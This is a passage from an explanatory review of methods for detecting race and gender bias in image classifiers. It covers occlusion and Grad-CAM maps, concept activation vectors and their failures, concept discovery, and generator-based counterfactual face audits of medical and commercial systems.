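|---|---|
| Complete image | 0.959 |
| Heart blurred | 0.913 |
| Image cropped tightly around the heart | 0.554 |
| Only the hand-drawn outlines of the heart | 0.742 |

With two equal groups, guessing gives 0.5. Most of the usable signal therefore seems to lie outside the heart. Grad-CAM maps for the complete images are consistent with this, as the strongest response was in the heart in only 6 percent of them, in other parts of the body in 42 percent, and on imaging artefacts such as faint echoes of the skin and fat in 50 percent.

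The last two rows of the table don't fit together well, however. The classifier reached an accuracy of 0.742 with the outlines of the heart but only 0.554 with the cropped image, which contains the heart itself. Perhaps the outlines revealed the heart's position in the frame, which cropping removes, or perhaps the classifier failed to learn from the few hundred participants available. A high score after retraining is stronger evidence that information is present than a low score is that it's absent.

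Lee and colleagues then trained the outlining program on cropped images. The difference in outline quality between Black and White participants shrank but didn't disappear. This result is better evidence about the program's behaviour than the race classifiers provide, because it measures the program's own output. It doesn't prove that the program had been using race, since cropping also removes other distractions and simplifies the task.

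In another check, they matched the participants by body-mass index as well as age. The accuracy of race classification fell to 0.554, but the difference in outlining quality remained. A program can evidently work less well for one group even when a classifier can hardly distinguish the groups.

### Information that is present and information that is used

Almost all of these experiments test whether a network can learn to identify race. An auditor usually wants to know whether a network trained to diagnose disease lets race affect its diagnosis. Suppose such a network reduces each scan to two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and calculates the disease score as

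$$z = 3h_1 + 0\,h_2 .$$

If $h_2$ is high for Black patients and low for everyone else, anyone can identify race almost perfectly from $h_1$ and $h_2$. The score ignores $h_2$ because its weight is 0. If the weight were 2, the network would use $h_2$, but a classifier trained to predict race from $h_1$ and $h_2$ would give the same result.

Banerjee and colleagues ran a test of this kind on real networks. They trained a network to detect disease, froze it, and trained a new final layer to predict race from its internal activations, which it did with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.86. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found significant information about age, race and sex in networks trained to detect several diseases from chest, eye and skin images.

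Gichoya and colleagues infer from their results, combined with disparities reported by other researchers, that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different racial groups. Their experiments don't establish this, and they acknowledge that the study found no new disparities. Trafton similarly reports in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* that diagnostic models seem to use race, gender and age as shortcuts.

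In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) consider it unclear how to establish that a model uses information about protected characteristics. Sutariya and Petersen summarise this line of work as showing that the disease networks encoded race about as strongly as a network trained only on everyday ImageNet photographs. Learning to diagnose disease had therefore added little to the encoding of race, which suggests that the networks used race as a shortcut only slightly, if at all. Differences in missed diagnoses between Black and White patients also tended to disappear after controls for age, sex and the distribution of disease.

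One way to connect presence with use is to weaken the information and see whether the unfairness shrinks. Sutariya and Petersen tried something close to this. They trained networks to diagnose disease from complete X-rays, from X-rays with everything outside the lungs and a margin around them masked, and from X-rays cropped to a rectangle around the lungs. They then measured how well a new final layer could identify race. On a collection that the networks hadn't trained on, the results were:

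| X-rays | AUC for race | AUC for diagnosis | Average difference between races in diagnosis AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Masked | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Cropped | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |

Masking removed the most information about race, but the difference in diagnostic performance stayed the same. Cropping removed less and reduced the difference slightly. On new patients from the training collection, cropping didn't reduce the information about race, and the difference grew slightly. These measurements support the claim that cropping can make race harder to identify on X-rays from outside the training collection, but not Sutariya and Petersen's broader claim that it is an effective way to reduce racial shortcut learning.

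*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* calculates the correlation between how strongly a model encodes a sensitive attribute and how unfair its predictions are. A strong correlation is better evidence than encoding alone that the model uses the attribute, though a third factor could increase both the encoding and the unfairness.

If scans from two racial groups were statistically identical, they would contain no information about race for a network to use, and no network could give the groups different scores on average. But the masking experiments yielded no practical way to remove all of this information from an X-ray while leaving it useful for diagnosis.

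### Hiding people in photographs

Photographs of everyday scenes can be divided more cleanly, because annotators can outline the people in them. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (Meister, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) examines how much of the information about gender comes from the person and how much from the rest of the picture in COCO and OpenImages, two large collections of such photographs. The labels "male" and "female" record how others described or perceived the people pictured, not how those people identify themselves.

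The researchers trained and tested a new network for each alteration. For COCO, the AUCs were:

| What was visible | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 0.934 |
| The person on a black background | 0.927 |
| The person's silhouette, white on black | 0.748 |
| A white rectangle where the person was, on black | 0.580 |
| The background, with the person's silhouette blacked out | 0.796 |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 0.708 |

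Blacking out a person along their outline removes their face and clothes but keeps their shape, which can show a skirt or long hair. Using a rectangle instead hides the shape and lowers the AUC for predicting gender from 0.796 to 0.708. The rectangle still reveals the person's size and position, but these alone give an AUC of only 0.580, so the surroundings must also contribute. Part of that contribution comes from objects. A simple model given only which of 80 kinds of object were in the photograph reached 0.754, with skateboards and ties associated with "male" and handbags and hair driers with "female".

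Even the average colour of the whole photograph, which is only three numbers, predicted gender with an AUC of 0.580. Meister and colleagues suggest this is because many photographs of men show grassy sports fields, and many photographs of women are close-ups of people with lighter skin.

They also examined an earlier method that tries to remove gender from photographs by erasing the most revealing pixels. About 77 percent of the pixels it erased were in the background. But people fill a fairly small part of most of these photographs, so the method probably still erased a larger share of the person than of the background.

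As with the X-rays, each new network shows what can be learned from the altered pictures. Removing the background from complete photographs hardly lowered the AUC, so a gender classifier may gain little from the skateboard when the person is visible. Meister and colleagues state that finding such cues in a dataset doesn't guarantee that a model trained for another task will learn them, or that learning them will cause harm.

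### Where a caption gets the word "man"

In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) tested more directly what models use, by asking whether models that caption photographs choose "man" or "woman" based on the person or the surroundings. An ordinary captioning model described women with male words in 34 percent of cases, and men with female words in 4 percent.

To find out why, they made occlusion maps of the trained model, covering each cell of a roughly 10 by 10 grid and recording how much less probable the correct word became. In photographs of men, the point with the largest effect lay on the person 40 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for a point chosen at random. When the largest effect was not on the person, it was on umbrellas and suitcases more often for "woman", and on trucks and pizzas more often for "man".

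The captioning model stayed the same throughout, so these maps are evidence about what it used. But they may exaggerate the role of the surroundings, because a person often fills several cells and stays partly visible when one is covered, while a single cell can hide a small object completely.

The researchers also built a model called Equalizer. They trained it partly on copies of the photographs in which a patch of average colour replaced the person, and penalised it for favouring either "man" or "woman" in these copies. They also rewarded confident, correct choices when the person was visible. In photographs of men, the peak of the occlusion map now fell on the person 51 percent of the time, and Grad-CAM maps shifted by a similar amount. Equalizer used male words for 13 percent of women, partly because it chose neutral words such as "person" more often. This shift in the maps came with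 a clear fall in mistakes, unlike the shift in the clothing maps.

The maps exposed a fault that matters for fairness. They could show whether the model relied on the person or the scene, because both occupy regions of the image. Dash and colleagues' broader claim, that covering image regions doesn't let anyone study fairness with respect to gender, is therefore too strong for this case. But the maps couldn't show which property of the person the model responded to. Burns, Hendricks and colleagues point out that Equalizer may rely on clothing such as dresses, which would be inappropriate for some uses, and a peak on the person doesn't show whether the model used the dress or the body under it.

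## Measuring concepts inside the network and linking them to image regions

To separate the dress from the body under it, a researcher can collect photographs of dresses, find how the network represents them internally, and test whether the output depends on that representation. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method of this kind, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). The user defines a concept with example pictures, so the concept can be a texture, a colour or a gender, and it needn't occupy a particular region of the image.

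### Testing with concept activation vectors

TCAV examines one layer of the network at a time. For a picture $x$, layer $l$ produces a list of activations, $f_l(x)$, and the rest of the network, $h_{l,k}$, turns that list into a raw score for class $k$. The method has five steps:

1. Collect pictures that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at layer $l$.
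3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The vector of length 1 at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the concept examples, is the concept activation vector $v_C$.
4. For each picture of the class, calculate how quickly the class score rises as the activations move in the direction of $v_C$.
5. Report the share of pictures for which the score rises.

Steps 4 and 5 are, in symbols,

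$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=\nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x))\cdot v_C,\qquad \mathrm{TCAV}=\frac{|\{x\in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x)>0\}|}{|X_k|},$$

where $X_k$ is the set of pictures of class $k$. If moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 87 of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.87.

Even a random set of pictures produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures in step 1, and discard the concept unless its scores consistently differ from 0.5.

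TCAV can be described as a perturbation method because it nudges each picture's activations slightly towards a concept, such as stripes, and measures the network's response. It doesn't remove any part of the picture, so there is nothing to fill with grey or blur. But the nudged activations may not correspond to any possible picture, and nobody can check by eye that only the stripes changed.

### Gender and race in general-purpose classifiers

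Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception v3, two widely used networks whose labels include neither gender nor race. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the label "apron", and a race concept was highly relevant to "ping-pong ball". The signal for race grew stronger in layers closer to the output. An occlusion map couldn't have tested race as a separate property, although it could have marked a person holding a bat.

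They also ran a test with an approximately known answer. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, varied how often the captions were correct, and trained four networks. Testing the networks on photographs without captions showed how much each one had relied on them. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers followed these results closely. Fifty people who saw saliency maps instead correctly judged whether the caption or the rest of the picture mattered more only 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The maps came from two gradient methods, so the comparison is only weak evidence about occlusion. The known answer itself depended on removing part of the picture, which was possible because a caption has a definite place.

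### The coloured-bar test

The main criticism of TCAV is that it can give a high score to a concept the classifier ignores. Goyal, Feder and colleagues, including Been Kim, the first author of the TCAV paper, showed this with their pictures of red and green bars. In one training set, 90 percent of the horizontal bars and 10 percent of the vertical bars were red. The network still learned to ignore colour, and gave the same answer when they changed only a bar's colour. The true concept effect of colour was therefore zero, but its TCAV score was 1.0.

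They found similar results with pasted objects and with a gender classifier on CelebA faces. The effects in the table are changes in the classifier's score. The researchers estimated the effects for hair by recolouring it with an image generator.

| Concept | Share of each class with the concept (%) | Concept effect | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60 and 40 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Red bar | 99 and 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
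| Pasted object | 60 and 40 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object | 99 and 1 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Blonde hair | 60 and 40 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Blonde hair | 99 and 1 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

The two columns measure different things, so an effect of 0.13 and a score of 0.72 don't contradict each other. The problem is the first row, because a concept with no effect should score about 0.5 or fail the significance test.

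Goyal, Feder and colleagues suggest that the correlation between colour and class is responsible. Suppose, for example, that a layer holds two numbers, $a$ for orientation and $b$ for colour, and the score for "horizontal" is $4a$. A vector for colour alone would be $(0, 1)$, and moving along it wouldn't change the score. But most of the red examples are also horizontal, so the linear classifier in step 3 may give orientation a little weight, producing a vector such as $(0.1, 0.995)$. The sensitivity is then $4 \times 0.1 = 0.4$ for every picture. The TCAV score is the fraction of pictures with positive sensitivity, however small, so it is 1.0.

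Repeating the test with new random pictures might not expose the mistake, because a correlation tilts the vector the same way each time and makes the result look reliable. Without a correlation, the vector would tilt towards "horizontal" in some runs and "vertical" in others, and the scores would average about 0.5.

### Better examples and better vectors

One remedy is to take the examples with and without the concept from the same class, which *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends in most cases. For the bars, this means comparing red horizontal bars with green horizontal bars, so that orientation can't help separate the two sets. For a smile classifier, it means comparing smiling women with smiling men. But makeup and hair length would still differ between those groups, so the vector for "woman" would still contain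 them.

Another remedy is to use a pattern concept activation vector, which is essentially the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. It is less sensitive to noise than a linear classifier's boundary, but the examples must be chosen just as carefully. In the 90/10 bar pictures, the red and green averages differ by 1.0 in colour and 0.8 in orientation, so the vector would mix the two.

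Users often judge a concept vector by how accurately its linear classifier recognises the concept in new pictures. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) shows why this can mislead. For each of 148 kinds of object, the researchers trained an ordinary linear classifier on the activations of a ResNet50 network. They then trained a second classifier, using as positive examples only pictures that the first had wrongly classified as containing the object. The second classifier for "horse" was therefore trained without any pictures of horses. On average, the second classifiers still recognised the object 74 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the ordinary classifiers and 50 percent for guessing.

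The pairs of vectors were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction. The vectors for "sink" and "toilet" scored 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute much of the overlap to spurious correlations. Some of it may instead come from real shared features, since a picture that a horse detector accepts by mistake may show a cow, which has many of the same features as a horse. In either case, high accuracy doesn't establish that a vector represents the concept it is named after. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds that concept vectors can be inconsistent between layers, entangled with other concepts and dependent on where the concept appears in the picture.

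### Separating learned shortcuts from correlated concepts

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) propose testing all the candidate concepts together. Their method, ICON, measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains, given the other concepts and the correct label. When several of these could explain the same variation, ICON assigns it to the one that contributes most. It also reports the share that none of them explains, which can indicate that an important concept is missing from the list.

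They tested ICON on photographs of skin lesions. They added the outline of a microscope lens to between 0 and 90 percent of the melanoma pictures and trained a network on each version of the dataset. The share ICON assigned to the lens in the networks' final outputs rose from about 0 to 43 percent as the networks relied more on the lens.

The researchers ran a harder test on the clean network, which had never seen the lens in training, using nine sets of pictures in which the correlation between lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the lens less than 1 percent of the importance in the last two layers for every set. A standard linear classifier gave it up to 12 percent, and that share rose with the correlation in the test pictures, although the network hadn't changed.

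The results for separate layers help distinguish information the network uses from information it only encodes. Early layers encoded the lens in both the clean network and one trained with the lens in 40 percent of its melanoma pictures. The lens disappeared from the later layers of the clean network, but in the other network it kept a large share through to the output. The same comparison on a diagnostic network that encodes race could give better evidence of whether the network uses race than training a new final layer to recognise it.

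Rane and colleagues also examined a network designed to identify binge drinkers from brain scans of middle-aged and older people in UK Biobank. It was right 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. ICON tested 30 candidate concepts and identified sex as a shortcut, while the linear classifiers' results were ambiguous. In a second network, which estimates a person's age from a brain scan, ICON found no substantial shortcut. The researchers report that independent checks supported their findings.

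This is some of the strongest evidence that a concept method can detect reliance on a sensitive attribute in a medical classifier, but assigning shared variation to the strongest contributor could hide a weaker shortcut. If a network used both sex and body size, most of their combined effect might be attributed to sex. In simulations with known answers, ICON's error in the last layer before the output was 0.22, compared with 0.39 for the best alternative, on a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is complete disagreement.

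### Discovering concepts and drawing a map for each

TCAV and ICON can test only the concepts that somebody supplies. CRAFT, a method by Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, looks for concepts in the network's own activations and then finds them in the picture:

1. Collect pictures that the network assigns to one class, including those it gets wrong, and cut them into smaller crops.
2. Record the activations for each crop as one row of a table, $A$.
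3. Find two smaller tables of non-negative numbers, $U$ and $W$, such that $A \approx UW^{\mathsf T}$. Each column of $W$ is a concept, meaning a pattern of activations that recurs across crops, and $U$ records how strongly each crop shows each concept.
4. Weaken the concepts by random amounts, rebuild the activations, run the rest of the network, and rank the concepts by their influence on the output.
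5. Trace each important concept back to the pixels to draw a separate map for it.

Step 4 is close to RISE, with concepts in place of regions. CRAFT multiplies the concept strengths by a random mask $M$ with values between 0 and 1, giving $\tilde A=(U\odot M)W^{\mathsf T}$. It then calculates the total Sobol index,

$$S_i^{T}=\frac{\mathbb E\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid M_{\sim i})\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

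where $Y$ is the network's output and $M_{\sim i}$ contains the mask values for every concept except $i$. The index is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if every other concept were held fixed.

Total Sobol indices can measure the importance of cues that can replace each other, such as the lipstick and long hair that an occlusion map misses. Suppose the score for "female" is 0.9 times the strength of whichever concept is stronger, lipstick or long hair, and both are at full strength in the original photograph. Each concept then has a total Sobol index of 0.6. The indices add up to more than 1 because each includes the effect of the interaction between the two concepts.

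Step 5 can also use occlusion or RISE, by covering parts of the picture and recording how much a concept's strength drops instead of the class score. In one example, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". An ordinary saliency map didn't explain the mistake, but CRAFT's maps marked two concepts. The researchers interpreted one as dirt, which is common in pictures labelled "shovel", and the other as ski trousers, which people often wear to clear snow.

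Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT on three scenarios that Colin, Fel and colleagues had used to measure whether explanations help people predict a classifier's answers. A score above 1 means people did better with the explanation than without it.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf, biased classifier | Leaves | Two kinds of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion map | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
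| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

The bias in the husky classifier was easier to recognise with concepts and maps together than with either alone. The advantage for leaves was small, and nothing helped with the foxes. None of the scenarios involved faces, so it is uncertain whether CRAFT would help people notice that a classifier responds to skin tone.

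### Comparing concept regions with decision regions

Shukla, Bharati and Turk (2023), in *CAVLI*, combine TCAV with LIME, the method that greys out random groups of super-pixels and fits a linear model to the scores. CAVLI fits two such models to the same masked pictures. One gives each super-pixel a weight $\beta$ for its influence on the class score, as in ordinary LIME. The other gives it a weight $\alpha$ for its influence on the picture's sensitivity to a concept, such as "grassland". The concept dependency score is

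$$\mathrm{CDS}=\mathrm{corr}(\alpha,\beta)\times S_{C,k,l}(x),$$

which is meant to be high when the same regions matter for both and the class score rises towards the concept.

The researchers applied this to three networks' predictions of "basketball", and defined race using photographs of African American faces. The average scores were:

| Concept | GoogLeNet | ResNet | Inception |
|---|---|---|---|
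| Ball | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Jersey | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Race | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Female | −0.03 | −0.20 | 0.09 |

Race scored nearly as high as the ball in two of the networks. Shukla and colleagues also trained a smile classifier on CelebA photographs selected to link smiling with women. The average score was 0.013 for smiling women and 0.004 for smiling men, consistent with the bias they had introduced. But both scores are tiny, and there was no unbiased classifier to compare them with.

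Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, acknowledges that the main weakness is that overlap between regions is only an association. Skin colour and smiling both occupy the face, so both could score highly when only one affects the classifier. In CAVLI, only the concept vector can resolve this ambiguity. Another problem is that the formula multiplies correlation by sensitivity, so two negative values produce a positive score. A correlation of −0.5 and a sensitivity of −0.4 give 0.2, the same as 0.5 and 0.4.

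*Visual-TCAV* (2024) similarly combines user-defined concepts with saliency maps to show where the network detects each concept. These maps could reveal that a vector for "smiling" responds to hair, but they couldn't separate two properties of the same patch of skin.

### A minimal set of neurons

In *OPTIMUS-Prime*, Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026) search inside the network for a minimal set of concepts that guarantees the prediction, much as other methods search the image for a smallest sufficient region. They define a concept as whatever activates one neuron, whether or not it means anything to people.

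Their method needs a layer whose values all lie between 0 and 1, followed by a linear layer that produces the class scores. It fixes the neurons in a set $S$ at their actual values $x_i$ and lets every other neuron take the value that would most favour a rival class $k$. The predicted class's lead in this worst case is

$$L_k(S)=c_k+\sum_{i\in S}d_{ik}\,x_i+\sum_{i\notin S}\min(0,\,d_{ik}),$$

where $d_{ik}$ is neuron $i$'s weight for the predicted class minus its weight for the rival, and $c_k$ is the same difference for the constant terms. The worst value for a free neuron is 0 if $d_{ik}$ is positive and 1 if it is negative. The set is sufficient if the lead stays above zero for every rival.

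Suppose a network chooses "cat" over "dog" using three neurons, with no constant terms:

| Neuron | Value | Weight for "cat" minus weight for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −1 |

With all three neurons fixed, "cat" leads by 1.8 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 2.1. If neuron 3 can vary, its worst value is 1 and the lead falls to 1.6. If neuron 2 can vary too, its worst value is 0 and the lead falls to 0.8. If neuron 1 can vary as well, the lead falls to −1, so neuron 1 alone is a minimal sufficient set.

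This solves two problems with searching among pixels. The guarantee covers every permitted value of the other neurons, so it doesn't depend on a choice of grey, blur or noise. Because the scores are linear, releasing another neuron can never increase the worst-case lead, so testing the neurons one at a time is enough to confirm that a set is minimal, which isn't true for pixels. A minimal set may still not be the smallest one, since the result depends on the order of testing.

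The sets are too large to be useful as a list of reasons. On photographs of cats, dogs and birds, Hoarau and colleagues needed on average 354 of 512 neurons with the search that found the smallest sets, and 434 when they tested the neurons in their original order. One likely reason is that the worst case includes combinations of neuron values that no photograph would produce. They trace the selected neurons back to the pixels and show the result as a heatmap. The guarantee applies only to the neurons, so covering everything outside the bright areas of the heatmap could still change the label.

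### Concepts without names and names without fixed meanings

Fel and colleagues tested whether people found CRAFT's concepts coherent. They showed participants five image crops, four from one concept and one from another, and asked them to find the odd one out. Machine-learning experts succeeded 70 percent of the time and other people 61 percent. Guessing would give 20 percent, so the concepts were fairly coherent. But Fel and colleagues also say that some concepts are hard to label and that people may see what they expect in them. If a concept's crops all showed smooth, pale cheeks, one auditor might label it "young", another "female" and a third "light skin".

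Naming a concept in advance doesn't guarantee that its meaning is clear either. *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (2023) explained the label "bathroom" using concepts such as "toilet" and "countertop", and found that these concepts were harder for a network to learn than "bathroom" itself. An explanation that uses them may describe something the classifier never learned to recognise.

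The choice of example and comparison pictures determines what a TCAV test for gender or race measures. When Kim and colleagues used a vector for "CEO" to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, probably because the example pictures showed suits. A vector for "woman" trained on fashion photographs could also include makeup and long hair, and a high TCAV score might then reflect makeup alone. If the examples for "Black" are faces and the comparison pictures are random scenes, the vector may partly represent the presence of any face, which would make race seem relevant to every label that usually comes with people. Comparing faces with faces avoids that error, but the vector still depends on the skin tones, ages, hairstyles and lighting in the chosen photographs. An auditor can estimate how much the choice of photographs affects the scores by training vectors on several independent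 sets of examples and checking whether the scores agree.

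## Changing attributes in face images to audit a classifier

An auditor can edit a photograph to make two versions of a face that differ in a chosen attribute, such as skin tone, and compare the classifier's outputs. People can inspect the edited images for unintended changes, whereas they can't look at an altered activation and check that only "woman" or "Black" changed. A smallest-change search looks for an edit that changes the decision, but this kind of audit can also find that the decision stays the same.

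Social scientists have long tested employers in this way. Shukla describes a study in which university faculty judged identical applications for a laboratory manager's job, submitted under the name "John" or "Jennifer", and significantly favoured John. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes such audit studies as a widely accepted gold standard for detecting discrimination. Swapping a name leaves the rest of an application unchanged, but changing a face requires an image generator, and much of the debate about face-image audits is about what else the generator changes.

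### Moving a face in one direction

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, audited a classifier that detects smiles in CelebA faces. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains an image generator against a second network that tries to tell its output from real photographs:

1. Train a generator $G$ that turns a list of 128 numbers, $z$, into a face, and an encoder that estimates $z$ for a given photograph.
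2. Encode 800 photographs with an attribute, such as heavy makeup, and 800 without it.
3. Use a linear classifier, as in TCAV, to find the attribute vector $d$, which points from the second set towards the first.
4. Generate a face from $z$ and another from $z + \lambda d$, with $\lambda$ between −1 and 1, and run the smile classifier on both.

For a full step, the average change in the score $f$ is the score sensitivity,

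$$S = \mathbb{E}_z\bigl[f(G(z+d)) - f(G(z))\bigr].$$

Unlike TCAV's vector, $d$ belongs to the generator and not to the classifier under audit, so every step along it produces a picture.

On ordinary photographs, the classifier wrongly labelled as smiling 19.0 percent of unsmiling faces with heavy makeup and 12.3 percent of those without. These groups contain different people, so makeup may not be the reason for the gap. Editing the images came closer to testing whether it was. Changing makeup, age, hair colour or stubble could flip the label even when the mouth looked nearly the same, and scores between 0.3 and 0.7 changed the most.

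But the makeup edit often changed the style or colour of the hair too, and sometimes its length. Denton and colleagues had balanced the examples for smiling and for CelebA's "Male" label, which reduced these side effects without removing them. They relied on their own inspection to confirm that the expression stayed the same. A change in the smile score after a makeup edit is therefore good evidence that something irrelevant to smiling affects the classifier, but weaker evidence that makeup is the cause.

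Denton and colleagues chose not to edit the "Male" attribute. CelebA labels it as a yes-or-no property, and the celebrities in the dataset show a narrow range of gender expression, so the vector would represent several stereotyped features together. They recommend editing observable facial features instead of unstable social categories.

### Gender and race in commercial services

*Gender Slopes* (Joo and Kärkkäinen, 2020) edits gender and race in face images using a generator called a Fader network. An encoder compresses the photograph $x$ to a description $E(x)$, and a decoder rebuilds the photograph from $E(x)$ and a separate value $a$ for an attribute such as gender. During training, another network learns to predict $a$ from $E(x)$, while the encoder learns to prevent this. If the encoder succeeds, $E(x)$ contains no information about gender, and the decoder has to take gender from $a$.

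As a precaution, they also gave the network other attributes, such as smiling and youth, as inputs they could hold fixed. As a second precaution, they pasted only the facial skin back into the original photograph, which left the hair, clothes and background unchanged.

They collected 64,500 photographs by searching for 129 job titles, then made seven versions of each that varied in gender and five that varied in race. They sent these versions to image-labelling services from Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai. If $y_k$ is the share of photographs that receive a label at step $k$, and $y_c$ is the share at the neutral midpoint, the slope is that of a straight line fitted to $y_k/y_c$. Suppose a service labels 100 neutral faces "scientist". A slope of 0.254 means that about 125 receive the label when the faces are moved one unit towards "male", and about 75 when they are moved one unit towards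 "female".

| Label | Service | Gender slope (positive means more often for masculine faces) |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary | Clarifai | −0.273 |
| Nurse | Google | −0.073 |
| Nurse | Amazon | −0.031 |
| Surgeon | Clarifai | 0.087 |
| Attorney | Amazon | 0.113 |
| Scientist | IBM | 0.254 |

The uniform and the hospital ward stayed the same in each set of photographs, so they can't explain why a more feminine face was more often labelled "nurse". This is much better evidence than a difference in labels between real photographs of male and female nurses. But the test only covers the features that were edited. A service that based the label "nurse" on long hair would have a slope near zero, because the edits never changed the hair.

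The services generally responded less to race, with exceptions such as IBM's label "President of the U.S." Its slope was −0.367, and the minus sign means that IBM applied the label more often to faces edited to look Black. Photographs of Barack Obama in the training data might explain this, though Joo and Kärkkäinen don't suggest it. All these numbers describe the services as they were in 2020.

### Estimating a concept's effect with a generator

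Goyal, Feder and colleagues used a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE) to estimate effects such as that of blonde hair on a gender classifier, discussed earlier with TCAV. The VAE's encoder and decoder take the class and the concept as separate inputs. The decoder-only method draws a random $z$, generates one face with the concept and one without it, and averages the difference in the classifier's score over many draws. The encoder-decoder method infers $z$ from a real photograph, generates a copy with the concept reversed, and compares the classifier's scores for the two images.

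One classifier learned from data in which 95 percent of the women and 5 percent of the men wore glasses. It gave a face with glasses a score of 0.88 for "woman" and gave the generated copy without glasses 0.40. For another classifier, trained with a 60/40 split, the score fell from 0.94 to 0.92 on its example.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues knew the exact effects of the coloured bars and the pasted objects on the classifier. Nobody knows the true effect of hair colour in real faces, so they compared their estimates for it with the effects of edits made by StarGAN, a separate generator that recolours hair convincingly.

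| Concept | Share of each class with the concept (%) | Reference | Decoder only | Encoder-decoder | Gap between groups of real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blonde hair | 60 and 40 | 0.049 (StarGAN) | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.152 |
| Blonde hair | 99 and 1 | 0.523 (StarGAN) | 0.585 | 0.513 | 0.752 |
| Red bar | 99 and 1 | 0.58 (exact) | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 99 and 1 | 0.694 (exact) | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 |

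The decoder-only estimate is closer to the reference than the raw gap is in every row. The encoder-decoder estimate agrees almost perfectly with StarGAN on faces, but it was only about half the true effect in the two rows with exact answers, and for the pasted object it was further off than the raw gap. It may agree with StarGAN on faces partly because both methods edit the same test photographs and compare scores.

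Goyal, Feder and colleagues propose two checks on a generator for cases where the true effect of a concept is unknown. Editing the class itself should have a large effect, and editing a meaningless concept assigned at random should have none. On coloured digits, editing the class had an effect of 0.152, out of a possible 0.2 or so, and editing the random concept had an effect of 0.003. A generator that fails these checks is probably unusable, but one that passes can still produce a wrong estimate for a particular concept, such as blonde hair.

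### Asking people what changed

In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) investigated whether skin tone caused the errors that *Gender Shades* had found among darker-skinned women. They assumed that the image generator would make mistakes and paid people to record them.

They started from 5,000 generated faces, which people rated for skin tone, hair length, gender, age and other attributes. From the ratings they calculated a direction for each attribute. These directions overlapped, and shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. The remedy is to subtract the overlap. With two directions of length 1, $n_h$ for hair and $n_g$ for gender, the corrected hair direction is

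$$\tilde n_h = n_h - (n_h\cdot n_g)\,n_g .$$

If $n_g = (1, 0)$ and $n_h = (0.6, 0.8)$, the corrected direction is $(0, 0.8)$, and moving along it no longer changes the gender reading.

They then generated 1,000 sets of eight faces, covering every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Five people rated every face for each attribute, and the study used these ratings as the true labels, so a face generated to look female counted as male if people saw a man. The whole study needed 520,000 ratings, which cost about $6,200 at 1.2 cents each. After removing unrealistic, ambiguous and young faces, the researchers had 5,335 left.

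They tested two gender classifiers they had trained, one on CelebA and one on FairFace, a more balanced collection. On their own version of the *Gender Shades* portraits, both performed worst on darker-skinned women, as the commercial programs had. On the generated faces, skin tone had a negligible effect, while perceived gender, hair length, age, makeup and facial hair had significant effects.

Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute the disagreement to hair length. Hardly any light-skinned women in the parliamentary portraits have short hair, so a classifier that mistakes short-haired women for men makes more errors on darker-skinned women. This changes the practical advice from adding darker-skinned women to the training data to adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races.

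This evidence is persuasive about the two classifiers but less so about the commercial programs, which the experiment didn't include. The original error rates are also still harmful. A woman misclassified because of her hair is no better off than one misclassified because of her skin, and if short hair is more common in one group, members of that group will be misclassified more often.

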